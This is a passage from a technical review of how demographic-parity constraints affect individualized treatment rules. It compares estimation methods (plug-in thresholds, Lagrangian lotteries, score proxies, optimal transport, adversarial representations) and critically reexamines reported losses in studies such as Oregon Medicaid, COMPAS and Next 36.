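The best rule under parity treats a person when δ > ωψ(S), but nobody observes δ, and the right ω depends on the distribution of δ within each group. An analyst has to estimate both from records of who received the treatment and how they fared. The most direct way is a plug-in procedure, which replaces the true quantities in the formula with estimates.

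### The plug-in procedure

Cui and colleagues proceed as follows for plain demographic parity:

1. Fit one neural network to the outcomes of treated people and another to the outcomes of untreated people. A person's estimated benefit, δ̂, is the predicted outcome with treatment minus the predicted outcome without it.
2. Count each group's share of the sample and compute the weights ψ from these shares.
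3. Write the treatment gap as a smooth function of ω. Instead of counting each person as treated or untreated, count a fraction that depends on how far δ̂ lies from the threshold. Someone exactly on the threshold counts as half a treatment, and someone above it by one bandwidth h, a small number the analyst chooses, counts as 84% of one.
4. Find the ω that brings the smoothed gap to the target by bisection.
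5. Treat everyone whose δ̂ is above the threshold for their group.

As published, step 4 conflicts with the theorem when the unconstrained gap is already within the tolerance. Under the theorem, ω should then stay at zero, but the written procedure searches for the ω that makes the gap zero. In the running example with a tolerance of 0.6, this would needlessly lower the gain from 0.625 to 0.5. An analyst can avoid this by checking the unconstrained gap first and leaving ω at zero if the gap is within the tolerance.

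Smoothing can also hide a large gap. In the earlier example with many tied benefits, 80% of group 0 have δ = −1, and at ω = 0.5 they sit exactly on their threshold. Smoothing counts half of them as treated, so the smoothed gap is zero. But step 5 treats either all of them or none, so the real gap is 40 percentage points in either direction. Using the smoothed fractions as probabilities in a lottery would fix this.

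If the rule cannot use the group label, the analyst must also model the probability that someone with given characteristics belongs to group 1. The search for ω is otherwise the same.

### How quickly the errors shrink

Cui and colleagues bound how far the learned rule's value can fall below that of the best unconstrained rule (Theorem 2). Part of the bound is the loss from parity itself, which more data can't remove. The rest comes from the neural networks, the estimated group shares and the smoothing, and it disappears as the sample grows and the bandwidth shrinks. Theorem 3 similarly bounds how far the gap can exceed the tolerance.

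The guaranteed rates are slow when there are many characteristics. Suppose the models have ten inputs and the true outcome functions have two well-behaved derivatives. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the networks' contribution to the value bound takes 128 times as much data, and halving the bound on the excess gap takes about two million times as much, even with the best choice of bandwidth and no unusual crowding of benefits near zero.

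That second figure is much too pessimistic for an analyst who sets ω on fresh records. The treatment gap depends on decisions and group membership, not on anyone's true benefit. Once δ̂ is fixed, even if it is a poor estimate, the analyst can apply it to people who weren't used to fit it, count how many in each group lie above each threshold, and choose ω accordingly. The error in the gap is then ordinary sampling error, which halves when the number of records quadruples. These records don't need outcomes, so a list of current applicants is enough.

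Errors in δ̂ lower the value instead, often only slightly. Suppose the model overstates every benefit in group 0 of the running example by 0.2. The procedure then treats 52.5% of each group rather than 50%. Parity still holds, and the gain falls by only about 0.001. An overstatement of 1 would lower the gain by 0.03.

### When the rule must be simple

The plug-in rule compares a neural network's output with a threshold. An agency that wants a short decision tree can't use this rule, and if it uses a Lagrangian penalty to choose a tree, it may miss the best one.

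Take the earlier population of two equal groups, where treatment helps 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. It benefits those people by 2 each and harms everyone else by 1. Suppose the agency has three rules to choose from, and one of them uses a screening question that only roughly identifies who would benefit:

| Rule | Treated in group 1 | Treated in group 0 | Gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those it would help | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 1.2 |
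| Use the screening question | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 0.9 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0.8 |

With a tolerance of 20 points, the screening question is the best single rule, but no penalty weight ω makes it score highest. The penalized gains are 1.2 − 0.4ω for treating those who would benefit, 0.9 − 0.2ω for the screening question, and 0.8 for treating everyone. Treating those who would benefit scores highest when ω is below 1, and treating everyone scores highest when ω is above 1. At ω = 1, both score 0.8 and the screening question scores 0.7. An analyst who raises ω until the gap is acceptable therefore ends up treating everyone, which gains 0.1 less than the screening question.

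The set of available rules is not convex, meaning that it lacks mixtures of its members. On a graph of gain against gap, the screening question lies below the straight line between the other two rules. A penalty can only find rules on the upper edge, so it misses the screening question.

A lottery fills in that line. If the agency treats everyone who would benefit and flips a coin for everyone else, it mixes the other two rules in equal parts. The gap is then 20 points and the gain is 1.0, which is 0.1 more than the best single rule achieves. That difference is the duality gap, the amount by which the Lagrangian overestimates what one rule can achieve. The agency has to flip the coin separately for each person. If it flipped once to choose a rule for the whole population, the gap would be either 40 points or zero.

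Zhou finds such lotteries with a procedure that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2018 for fair classification. It alternates between the rule and the multiplier:

- At the current multiplier, find the rule in the class with the highest penalized gain. This is a weighted classification problem, in which each person's label is the sign of δ̂ − ωψ and the weight is its size.
- If that rule's gap is above the tolerance, raise the multiplier. If it is below, lower it.
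- After many rounds, return a lottery over all the rules found along the way.

In the example, the multiplier stays near 1 and the rounds divide about equally between the two outer rules, which gives the coin flip. The result is a saddle point, meaning that no change of rule can raise the penalized gain and no change of multiplier can lower it. The guarantee assumes that the computer can find the best rule in each round, which is hard for some classes of rules. It also requires a lottery, so two people with identical records may get different decisions. If an agency won't accept that, Zhou suggests replacing the yes-or-no decision with a smooth loss function, which gives up the guarantee of finding the best rule.

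Zhou also adds a safeguard against rules that satisfy parity only in the sample. The method splits the data in half and solves the problem on one half. It uses the variability of the parity gap in that half to set a margin, then solves again on the other half with the tolerance reduced by that margin. The second solution cannot have a much lower value or a much larger gap than the first. This restriction makes the error depend on how variable the good rules are, instead of on the most variable rule in the class.

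Such a margin can be large. With 5,000 people per group, half of them treated, the gap has a standard error of one percentage point. To be 95% sure of meeting a tolerance of 5 points, a planner would need to aim for a gap of about 3.4 points. In the running example, that stricter target would raise the cost of parity from 0.101 to 0.109. With 500 people per group, the margin would be 5.2 points, which is more than the tolerance.

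A solver can instead search for the best single rule directly. *Fair Policy Targeting* does this for its own fairness criterion with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For demographic parity, each person's decision would be a variable equal to 0 or 1, and further constraints would force these decisions to agree with some rule in the class. The gain and the gap are both weighted sums of the decisions, so the program can represent them exactly. In the example, the solver would choose the screening question. Computing time can grow exponentially with the number of people, so the method suits simple rules and moderate samples. A rule that is provably optimal in the sample may also not be optimal for people outside it.

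### Replacing the gap with a difference in averages

Most machine-learning methods improve a rule by making many small adjustments to its parameters. As Lipton and colleagues note about similar measures, the treatment gap changes only when someone crosses the decision boundary, so small adjustments usually leave it unchanged. The gap therefore provides little guidance on which adjustments to make, and many methods instead constrain a smoother quantity that tends to move with it.

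Cui, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Parity-aware Individualized Treatment Rules*, use the covariance between the group label and the score whose sign decides the treatment as a proxy for disparity. The problem then becomes a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve quickly. They acknowledge that zero covariance doesn't guarantee parity and offer a nonlinear alternative that detects more complicated forms of dependence.

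With two groups, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' average scores, so setting it to zero equalizes the averages. Kim and Zubizarreta do the same with the estimated benefit. They look for the function closest to δ, in squared error, that satisfies their constraint on the group averages. *Advancing Fairness in Precision Medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends fairness constraints on estimated benefits to medical studies in which some patients' follow-up ends before the outcome is known.

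If Kim and Zubizarreta's model is flexible enough to fit δ and may use the group label, requiring equal average scores (a tolerance of zero) gives the solution δ − λψ(S), where λ is p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' average benefits. This has the same form as the best rule under parity and differs only in the multiplier, which equalizes average scores instead of treatment rates.

The two multipliers are sometimes equal. In the running example, the average benefits are 1 and −1, so λ is 0.5, the same as ω, and the method finds the best parity rule. But suppose the groups are the same size, and benefits are equally likely to be +9 or −1 in group 1 and +1 or −1 in group 0. The best unconstrained rule treats half of each group, so parity doesn't require any loss of benefit. But the average benefits are 4 and 0, and equalizing them means subtracting 2 from every score in group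 1 and adding 2 to every score in group 0. Everyone in group 0 then has a positive score and is treated, while half of group 1 still is. The constraint has created a gap of 50 percentage points in treatment rates and reduced the gain from 2.5 to 2.25.

Kim and Zubizarreta say that their method is meant to make the estimated benefits fair, and that a fair targeting rule requires a different method. Their appendix considers two groups whose benefits follow bell curves, with one average slightly above zero and the other slightly below. The averages are close enough to satisfy a small tolerance, but if the curves are narrow enough, nearly everyone in one group is treated and nearly nobody in the other. By their formula, the gap in treatment rates approaches 100 percentage points, although the text gives the limit as one half.

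*Too relaxed to be fair* examines the limits of several popular approximations to fairness constraints for classifiers. Based on the examples above, such an approximation is best used in treatment rules only to learn a score. The analyst can then set the thresholds by counting treatment rates on fresh records, which restores parity even if the approximation did not achieve it.

### Aligning whole distributions of scores

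Giving both groups the same distribution of scores, not just the same average, guarantees equal treatment rates. Cui, Ji and colleagues do this with the averaging by rank described in the section on the size of the loss. This is a form of optimal transport, which moves the scores as little as possible, and it works on scores from any existing method.

The result is the best parity rule if the score is δ. But many methods are designed only to get the sign of the score right, since the sign alone decides the treatment. Suppose such a method returns δ for group 1 of the running example and 3δ for group 0. The unconstrained rule stays the same, but after transport the rule treats 37.5% of each group instead of 50%, and the gain is 0.469 instead of 0.5. Optimal transport minimizes a bound on the lost value, and that bound assumes all scores are on the same scale.

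To break ties, the method adds a small random number to each score before ranking it. It does this several times and averages the results. In the example with many tied benefits, a single draw works as a lottery and treats 60% of each group. Averaging many draws gives all the tied people nearly the same score again, and the 40-point gap returns.

For planners who want only partial parity, Cui, Ji and colleagues blend the original and transported scores. People with large benefits or harms keep scores close to their originals, and a tuning parameter sets how far everyone else's scores move. The analyst chooses the parameter to meet a target such as the 80% rule. In the running example, blending reproduces the best thresholds for the remaining gap, but it generally won't when the groups differ in size.

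*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) aligns numerical predictions only above a chosen cutoff, and leaves lower predictions unchanged except for capping them at the cutoff. A treatment rule needs even less alignment, because parity depends only on the share of each group above the threshold.

### Removing group information before deciding

Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2024) instead change the inputs to the rule. Their method converts people's characteristics into a list of numbers, called a representation, that is meant to carry no information about the sensitive group. A separate stage then learns a treatment rule from that representation. Any rule that uses only the representation treats the groups at equal rates, so the planner can change the rule later without checking parity again.

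How much information the conversion discards depends on whether it is allowed to use the group label. If it isn't, and the records in the 80% and 40% example contain only whether each person would benefit, the representation must leave that information out entirely, and the best remaining rule is to treat everyone.

If the conversion may use the label, it can do much better. In the running example, a representation that keeps only each person's rank within their group carries no group information, yet it leads to the best parity rule, because the average benefit at a given rank is positive for exactly the top half. But when the two stages are separate, one removes information without accounting for what the other will need. Cui and colleagues also object that this method gives policymakers no control over the size of the gap.

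*FairITR*, by Chen and colleagues, trains both parts together and allows more than two treatments. Parity then means that every group has the same probability of receiving a given option. Their measure of disparity is half the sum of the absolute differences in these probabilities. With two options, it equals the usual treatment gap.

The method trains two models against each other. The main network recommends a treatment, and a second model, the adversary, predicts each person's group from the main network's last hidden layer. Training rewards the main network for good treatment outcomes and penalizes anything that improves the adversary's predictions. At the global optimum of this game, the hidden layer has the same distribution in both groups, and Chen and colleagues prove that any recommendation based on that layer then satisfies parity.

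They acknowledge that adversarial training is unstable and may not reach this optimum, so they add a penalty on the covariance between the group label and the network's output. But the adversary in their experiments is a linear classifier, which can't tell two groups apart if their hidden layers have the same average, however much the distributions differ in other ways. The covariance penalty also compares only averages. The proof therefore doesn't cover the method as they ran it, and its parity has to be measured afterwards, as with other methods.

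The Lagrangian approach also works with several treatments. With K options, exact parity imposes K − 1 separate constraints, so K − 1 multipliers are enough. The rule subtracts each option's multiplier times ψ(S) from its expected outcome, then gives each person the option with the highest result, breaking ties by lottery. An analyst who can estimate each option's outcome reasonably well could use this approach instead of an adversary.

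### How a learned rule can fail

A rule can satisfy parity exactly in the training data and miss it elsewhere. Flexible models fit some of the noise in their training data, so their scores are distributed differently for the people they were trained on than for everyone else. Thresholds that equalize the groups' treatment rates in training therefore won't equalize them for new people. When this happens, the gap between the groups' rates is near zero in training and clearly larger on held-out records. If the gap is acceptable on held-out records but grows after the programme starts, this suggests that the applicants have changed, and the planner should then reset the thresholds.

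Small groups make it hard to tell whether a learned rule satisfies parity. With 500 held-out people in each group and half of them treated, the measured gap in treatment rates has a margin of error of about 6 points. If 950 of the 1,000 people belong to one group and 50 to the other, the margin is about 14 points, so a measured gap of 3 points is weak evidence that the true gap is small.

An unbalanced sample can also pull the rule towards the larger group. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, find that parity-based training can favour the majority group. Some of this pull is correct, because the best common rate lies closer to the larger group's unconstrained rate. It becomes a mistake when the group shares in the sample differ from those in the population. Suppose group 1 is half the population in the running example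 but only 20% of the sample. The plug-in procedure would then give a common rate of 35%, for a gain of 0.455 instead of 0.5. The parity gap would still be zero, and testing on held-out records from the same sample would not reveal the error. Using the population's group shares to compute ψ corrects it.

Errors in δ̂ near a threshold reduce value only slightly if treatment rates stay the same, because they swap people whose adjusted benefits are almost equal. They matter when many people are near the threshold, since a tiny change in the model can then move a large part of a group from untreated to treated. An analyst can detect this by refitting the model on different parts of the data. If the gap or the list of people selected changes a lot between fits, many people are near the threshold, and a lottery may be safer than a sharp cutoff.

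The hardest mistake to notice is computing a rule's value from the same δ̂ that was used to choose the rule. The unconstrained rule treats everyone with a positive δ̂, so no other rule can score higher by that measure, and parity will never seem to improve outcomes even if it does. If the treatment did nothing for anyone, but a faulty model estimated the benefits given in the running example, the analyst would also report a cost of 0.125 when the true cost is zero.

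Cui and colleagues' study of health insurance in Oregon is open to this problem. They estimate each rule's value by averaging a neural network's δ̂ over everyone in a test set, with zero for anyone the rule leaves untreated. Testing on new people doesn't correct errors in the network's estimates for them. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using recorded outcomes on their test sets, weighted by the probability of treatment.

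### Estimating the cost

A sound estimate of the cost uses recorded outcomes from people who had no part in choosing either rule. The analyst learns the unconstrained rule and the parity rule on one part of the data, and then computes a doubly robust score for each person in the other part:

Γ = m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/π₁ − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − π₁).

Here m₁ and m₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, A is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the rest, and π₁ is the probability of receiving it. The score starts from the predicted benefit and corrects it with the person's actual outcome. "Doubly robust" means that the average score is right in large samples if either the outcome predictions or the treatment probabilities are right. In a randomized trial the probabilities are known, so a bad outcome model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

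The predictions for each person should come from models that weren't trained on that person's data. Kim and Zubizarreta do this by cross-fitting. They divide the data into parts and predict outcomes in each part with models trained on the other parts.

The estimated cost is then the average of

Γ × (d_U − d_C),

where d_U and d_C are the decisions of the unconstrained rule and the parity rule. Anyone whom both rules treat alike contributes zero. The standard error is the standard deviation of these products divided by the square root of the number of held-out people, and the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side.

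Computing the interval directly for the difference between the two rules' gains makes it narrower. Suppose the running example describes a coin-flip trial with 2,000 held-out people, and the outcomes of similar people have a standard deviation of 3. The margin of error for the difference is about 0.13. Estimating the two gains separately gives each a margin of about 0.19, and combining these as if they were independent gives 0.27, about twice as wide. The direct interval is narrower because the rules disagree about only a quarter of the population, and the noise from everyone else cancels when one gain is subtracted from the other.

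Even the better interval runs from about zero to 0.26 if the estimate equals the true loss of 0.125. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 would take about 14,000 held-out people. A study with a few hundred held-out people can easily miss a loss that is a fifth of the whole gain, so "no significant loss" is weak evidence that the loss from parity is small. The upper end of the interval is more useful because it shows the largest loss consistent with the data.

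Chen and colleagues report standard errors over ten random splits of each data set. These measure how much the results vary with the split and the training run, but they understate the uncertainty about the population because the splits reuse many of the same people.

The cost also needs to be reported with the held-out gap. In the running example, a rule that was meant to achieve exact parity but leaves a gap of 8 points would have a cost of about 0.088, almost 30% below the cost of true parity. The interval compares two learned rules, which may both fall short of the best ones, so the estimated cost can be negative. A negative estimate may be noise, or the unconstrained rule may have relied on errors in δ̂ that parity happened to offset.

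## What losses have studies measured?

Most studies with real data report small losses from parity, often around 1%, but studies of pretrial release and entrepreneurship training suggest losses of roughly 10% or more. In simulations, where researchers know the true benefits, the loss ranges from 2% to 72%. These figures differ partly because studies calculate the percentages from different bases. Several of the smallest losses are too small to detect with the available data.

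### Losses of around 1%

In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Cui and colleagues use records of 7,135 participants. The treatment is free care through Medicaid, and the outcome is a person's medical debt, negated so that less debt counts as better. The sensitive groups are people who provided their materials in English and those who didn't.

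With a tolerance of 25 percentage points, the learned rule had a gain of $982 per person and a gap of 23 points on held-out people. With exact parity as the target, the gap fell to 2 points and the gain fell to $973, a loss of about $9, or 1%. Most of the loss occurred near exact parity, as the theory predicts. Tightening the tolerance from 30 points to 15 lowered the gain by $1.20, and going from 15 to zero lowered it by another $7.80.

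The paper gives no figures for the unconstrained rule, so the full cost may be more than $9, though probably not by much. Each extra point of tolerance adds at most as much value as the one before, and the ten points between 15 and 25 added $1.60. Even if the unconstrained gap were 100 points, the remaining 75 points would add at most $12 at that rate, for a total loss of at most $21, or about 2%.

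These differences are small compared with the noise. The gain has a standard deviation of about $44 across the five splits of the data. Some of that variation affects both rules equally and would cancel in the difference, but the paper doesn't report how much. A second set of runs, which required parity only within each of three income bands, found a loss of about $5, or 0.5%. At a tolerance of 30 points, where neither constraint should have much effect, the gain was $993 in those runs and $982 in the runs for plain parity. This $11 gap gives a rough idea of the noise, and it is larger than the loss the runs were meant to measure.

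Two limitations of the study matter more than the noise. First, the $9 is a loss in predicted savings, because each rule was scored using a neural network's estimates. Second, the lottery randomized the chance to apply for Medicaid, but the treatment in this analysis is receiving Medicaid care. People who completed an application may have differed from those who didn't in ways that weren't recorded.

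Cui and colleagues also ran two rival methods on the same data. Kim and Zubizarreta's method, which equalizes average scores, gained $708 with a gap of 5 points. Frauen and colleagues' representation method gained $961 with a gap of 2 points. The paper calls both shortfalls substantial, though the second is only $12, well within the noise. The first is $265, but it isn't a cost of parity, because a rule with a smaller gap avoided it.

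Chen and colleagues score their rules on recorded outcomes, using three public data sets:

- **Heart catheters:** 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a diagnostic catheter placed in the heart within 24 hours of admission. The outcome is survival for 30 days, and the groups are patients with and without private insurance. Doctors chose who got the catheter.
- **Marketing emails:** 64,000 customers randomly assigned to one of three strategies. The outcome is a visit to the website within two weeks, and the groups are customers who had and hadn't bought women's merchandise in the previous year.
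- **Stroke drugs:** 19,435 patients randomly assigned to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. The outcome is being alive and independent after six months, and the groups are patients in richer and poorer countries.

Compared with the best-scoring method that ignored fairness, the fair rule did worse by 0.5 percentage points on the catheter data and 0.1 points on the email data, and better by 0.5 points on the stroke data. The standard errors of the individual values range from 0.1 to 0.5 points, so none of these differences can be clearly distinguished from noise.

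(The catheter values are all around 35%. In the original 1996 analysis of these patients, roughly two thirds survived 30 days, so the outcome may be coded the wrong way round. If it is, a higher value is worse.)

In the email result, the gap fell from 50 points to 5, while the visit rate fell by a tenth of a point. There may have been little to lose, since all ten methods in the comparison, with and without fairness adjustments, had visit rates between 18.25% and 18.40%. Sending every customer the same email would satisfy parity automatically, but the paper doesn't report the visit rate for that approach.

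Chen and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, between the same neural network with and without its fairness components. Adding these components lowers the value by less than 1% on the email and stroke data, a loss they call negligible. For the emails, however, 1% of the value is 0.18 points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst of the ten methods. They also find that a stronger penalty can cut the email gap from just under 5 points to about 2, but visits then fall more.

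Removing the group label from the inputs was an unreliable substitute for a constraint. With one standard method, it cut the gap from 22 points to 8 on the stroke data, but only from 50 to 48 on the email data. With a related method, the gap rose from 10 points to 11 on the catheter data.

The slight fall in employment chances that Bearth and colleagues found among readable rules for Swiss job programmes belongs with these results.

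### Larger losses in pretrial release and entrepreneurship training

Kim and Zubizarreta study 5,188 defendants from the data set on COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. The treatment is release before trial, the outcome is rearrest within two years, and the groups are Black and white defendants. The rule uses race, age, sex and number of prior arrests. Without a constraint, the gap in release rates was 32 points, with Black defendants detained more often. With the constraint's tolerance set to zero, the gap fell to 9 points, and the estimated risk of rearrest rose from 27% to 34%.

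This amounts to 70 more rearrests per 1,000 defendants, an increase of about a quarter, which is hard to describe as small, though the paper calls it "a small impact on the risk". The paper gives no standard errors, but the 7-point rise is probably more than noise. The test set had about 1,700 people, and if judges had released half of them, the margin of error for a difference between two rules would be roughly 4 points at most.

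This is still a poor estimate of the loss from parity. The method constrained average scores instead of decisions, which is why a 9-point gap in release rates remained. Constraining release rates directly might have closed the gap with a smaller loss. The method also required average scores to match among people who benefit from release. Estimated risks for rules that ignored fairness ranged from 25% to 33%, so the choice of method mattered about as much as the constraint.

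In an older study of bail decisions in Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and others (2017) estimated that released defendants would commit about 9% more violent crime under equal detention rates for Black and white defendants than under a rule designed only for public safety. That figure and the 26% rise in rearrests count different crimes, so we can learn little about either method from the difference between them.

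Two papers use data from Next 36, a Canadian entrepreneurship programme for undergraduates. The data cover 335 applicants, 89 of them women, and the outcome is whether a person worked in a start-up afterwards. *Fair Policy Targeting* limits the programme to 150 places and looks for the rule with the smallest gap among those on the Pareto frontier. When the rule could use details such as an applicant's major and years of entrepreneurship, the results were:

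| Rule | Women in start-ups | Men in start-ups | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average outcome | 37.6% | 27.2% | 30.0% |
| Best average outcome, without using gender | 28.8% | 28.5% | 28.6% |
| Smallest gap on the frontier | 43.3% | 20.8% | 26.8% |

The last column weights the paper's figures by the shares of women and men. Choosing the rule with the smallest gap lowered the overall rate by 3.2 points, or 11%. As one would expect with limited places, women gained and men lost, with men as a group losing about three start-up workers for each one that women gained. When the rule could use only interview scores, school rank and gender, the two criteria gave identical results, so the loss was zero.

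The sample is too small to tell which figure is more accurate. Even a simple proportion among 89 women has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The rule with the smallest gap on the frontier also may not satisfy parity, and the paper shows the remaining gaps only in a chart.

Cui, Ji and colleagues train their rules on half of the applicants, using interview scores and school rank, and test them on the other half. Their unconstrained rule admits too few women to meet the 80% rule. They report that adjusting the scores to meet it causes "a slight decrease in value", which they show only in a chart. With about 168 people in the test half, a rule's estimated success rate has a standard error of around 5 percentage points, which is too large to tell a slight decrease from a considerable one.

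### Smaller gaps without a parity constraint

Some of the most favourable results come from improving a poor rule. Zhou studies supervised release with electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, where a grid of two risk scores determines the recommendation for each defendant. To Zhou's knowledge, nobody had used data to choose the grid's cutoffs. Under the existing grid, the largest gap in supervision consistent with the data was 5.7 percentage points. A redesigned grid, chosen only to lower the combined loss from missed court dates and supervision, reduced that gap to 2.5 points. Letting the grid vary with age reduced it to 2.2 or 2.3.

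Most of the improvement therefore came from replacing an inefficient grid, with no fairness penalty. Zhou also varies a direct penalty on the gap and finds that supervision of non-white defendants can fall substantially with little increase in cost. The gap between men and women could shrink much less. The paper shows the values for this exercise only in a chart.

Zhou's other case study covers text messages reminding people in San Francisco to complete an interview to keep their food benefits. It examines why results are unequal and does not measure the loss from parity. Completing the interview was about equally valuable to the white and non-white recipients whom a targeted rule would select, but the reminders did less to get non-white recipients to complete it. The value of completing the interview was also less closely related to how much people responded to the reminders among non-white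 recipients, with a rank correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.68 among white recipients.

Zhou constructs an example in which narrowing such a gap loses little value. Two groups benefit equally from a treatment, but one lives in places where people respond less to encouragement. A rule that ignores location cuts the gap in encouragement from 12.3 points to 0.9 and loses 1.4% of the value. The example shows that a small loss is possible, but it doesn't establish that small losses are typical.

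### Simulations, where the true benefits are known

In a simulation, researchers choose the formula for δ, so they can calculate a rule's true gain. Cui and colleagues ran four simulations, each 200 times. With 2,000 observations, moving from the loosest tolerance to exact parity lowered the gain by 1.8% in Case 1 and 9% in Case 2. Cases 3 and 4 required parity only within two categories of people, with losses of 33% and 7%. Averaging over 200 runs makes the simulation error much smaller than these differences.

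The paper again leaves out the unconstrained rule. In Case 1, its formulas imply an unconstrained gap of about 15 points, the same as the loosest tolerance, so 1.8% is close to the full loss from parity. In the other cases, the full loss may be higher.

The loss in Case 3 was 33%, but in absolute terms it was 0.096, less than the 0.149 lost in Case 4. The percentage is high because the learned rule had a small gain to start with. Much of this shortfall was due to a lack of data. At exact parity, the Case 3 gain rose from 0.022 with 500 observations to 0.199 with 2,000, so collecting more data added more than dropping the constraint would have.

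The choice of method also mattered more than parity in Cases 1 and 2, where the two rival methods gained 12% to 25% less than the direct method. In Case 2, the score method also had the larger gap, at 12 points compared with 3.

Kim and Zubizarreta's simulation shows the same problem with constraining scores. In their example where δ is half the cube of a single characteristic, equalizing the average scores reduces welfare by 0.13, or about 12% of the gain, and brings the two groups' treatment rates closer together. Exact parity of decisions reduces welfare by only 0.048.

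### A percentage of what?

Studies most often report the loss as a percentage of the total outcome instead of the gain from treatment, which can make the loss look much smaller. In the first simulation by Cui, Ji and colleagues, raising the required ratio of treatment rates from 0.5 to 1 reduces the total outcome from 11.32 to 10.89, a loss of under 4%. But treating nobody already yields 10, so the gain from treatment falls from 1.32 to 0.89, a loss of about a third.

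This simulation is simple enough to solve exactly. The best unconstrained rule gains 1.875 and the best rule under parity gains 1.406, so parity reduces the gain by exactly a quarter, or about 4% of the total. The learned parity rule gained 0.52 less than the best parity rule, so imperfect learning from 500 observations reduced the gain by more than parity did.

The table compares the studies. Where a paper reports only the total outcome, and not what the outcome would be if nobody were treated, the share of the gain lost is unknown.

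| Data | What the method constrains | Gap in treatment rates | Result | Loss, share of total | Loss, share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, Cui and colleagues | Decisions | 23 → 2 points | Gain $982 → $973 | Unknown | 1% |
| COMPAS, Kim and Zubizarreta | Average scores | 32 → 9 points | Rearrests 27% → 34% | 26% | Unknown |
| Next 36, *Fair Policy Targeting* | Decisions, on the Pareto frontier | Chart only | In start-ups 30.0% → 26.8% | 11% | Unknown |
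| Catheters, Chen and colleagues | Hidden layer and average scores | 5 → 1 points | Survival 36.2% → 35.7% | 1.4% | Unknown |
| Emails, Chen and colleagues | Hidden layer and average scores | 50 → 5 points | Visits 18.4% → 18.3% | 0.5% | Unknown |
| Stroke, Chen and colleagues | Hidden layer and average scores | 7 → 4 points | Good outcomes 37.9% → 38.4% | No loss | No loss |
| Simulated Case 1, Cui and colleagues | Decisions | 15 → 3 points | Gain 1.95 → 1.91 | Unknown | 1.8% |
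| Simulated Case 2, Cui and colleagues | Decisions | 15 → 3 points | Gain 0.82 → 0.74 | Unknown | 9% |
| Simulated Case 3, Cui and colleagues | Decisions within categories | 19 → 4 points | Gain 0.30 → 0.20 | Unknown | 33% |
| Simulated Case 4, Cui and colleagues | Decisions within categories | 25 → 5 points | Gain 2.08 → 1.93 | Unknown | 7% |
| Simulated Experiment 1, Cui, Ji and colleagues | Whole distribution of scores | Ratio 0.54 → 1.00 | Value 11.3 → 10.9 | 4% | 32% |
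| Simulated Experiment 2, Cui, Ji and colleagues | Whole distribution of scores | Ratio 0.54 → 1.00 | Value 10.5 → 9.5 | 9% | 72% |
| Simulated Experiment 4, Cui, Ji and colleagues | Whole distribution of scores | Ratio 0.57 → 0.98 | Value 38.7 → 36.9 | 5% | 25% |

The table omits Experiment 3 because its value without treatment is harder to work out. Its total outcome fell by 19%. For the other three experiments, the shares of the gain can be calculated from the simulation formulas.

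Even the share of the gain can mislead when a treatment helps nearly everyone. In Oregon, the $982 is the gain over giving nobody free care. Giving it to everybody would satisfy parity, and if that alone saved $965 per person, choosing recipients individually would add only $17. The $9 loss, about 1% of the $982, would then be more than half of the $17. The paper doesn't report the gain from treating everybody, so readers can't tell how much of the benefit of choosing recipients individually is lost under parity.

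A study could prevent most of this confusion by reporting the outcomes of treating nobody and treating everybody alongside those of its two learned rules. None of the real-data studies in the table does this or gives a confidence interval for the loss itself.

### What holds across the studies

When researchers tightened the constraint step by step within one method, value almost always fell, usually most in the last steps. In Case 4 of Cui and colleagues, lowering the tolerance from 25 points to 20 reduced the gain by 0.016, and lowering it from 5 to zero reduced the gain by 0.045. Case 3 and the Oregon data follow the same pattern. Experiments 2 and 4 in Cui, Ji and colleagues don't, but those experiments tighten a ratio, and the method they use doesn't always find the best rule for a given gap.

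The size of the loss often depends more on the method used to impose parity than on parity itself. Constraining average scores caused a large loss in every comparison with a direct constraint on decisions, and it left a wider gap between groups on the Oregon data and in Case 2. A large loss under such a method is therefore weak evidence that parity itself requires a large loss.

The evidence for a small loss is also limited. The real-data studies that found one either used a model to evaluate their assignment rules or were too imprecise to distinguish the loss from zero. They also don't show how much benefit individual targeting had produced before parity was imposed. The small losses could therefore mean either that parity reduces the benefit of targeting only slightly or that targeting had produced little benefit to lose.

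## Is a loss in recorded outcomes a loss in real welfare?

Every loss in these studies is measured in a recorded outcome, such as medical debt, rearrests or visits to a website. Testing on held-out people can't correct errors in those records. If the errors are worse for one group, parity can lower a rule's recorded value while raising its true value.

### Records that understate one group's benefit

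Suppose true benefit δ is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in each of two equal-sized groups. The records understate every benefit in group 1 by 0.5, so recorded δ in that group runs from −1.5 to 0.5. A planner who trusts the records then treats members of group 1 only if their true benefit is above 0.5. Under parity, the planner treats 37.5% of each group, the rate at which the recorded marginal benefits of the two groups average zero. The true cutoff is then 0.25 in both groups.

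| Rule | Treated (group 1, group 0) | Recorded gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best by the records | 25%, 50% | 0.1563 | 0.2188 |
| Best by the records, with parity | 37.5%, 37.5% | 0.1406 | 0.2344 |
| Best by true benefits | 50%, 50% | 0.1250 | 0.2500 |

Parity lowers the recorded gain by 0.0156 and raises the true gain by the same amount. The increase is half of the 0.0313 lost through the biased records. Of the three rules, the one with the highest true gain has the lowest recorded gain.

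That rule satisfies parity too. The planner misses it because the biased records still lower the common rate. In a case like this, with benefits spread evenly, the fraction of the damage that remains under parity equals the understated group's share of the population. If group 1 made up 20% of people, parity would undo 80% of the damage.

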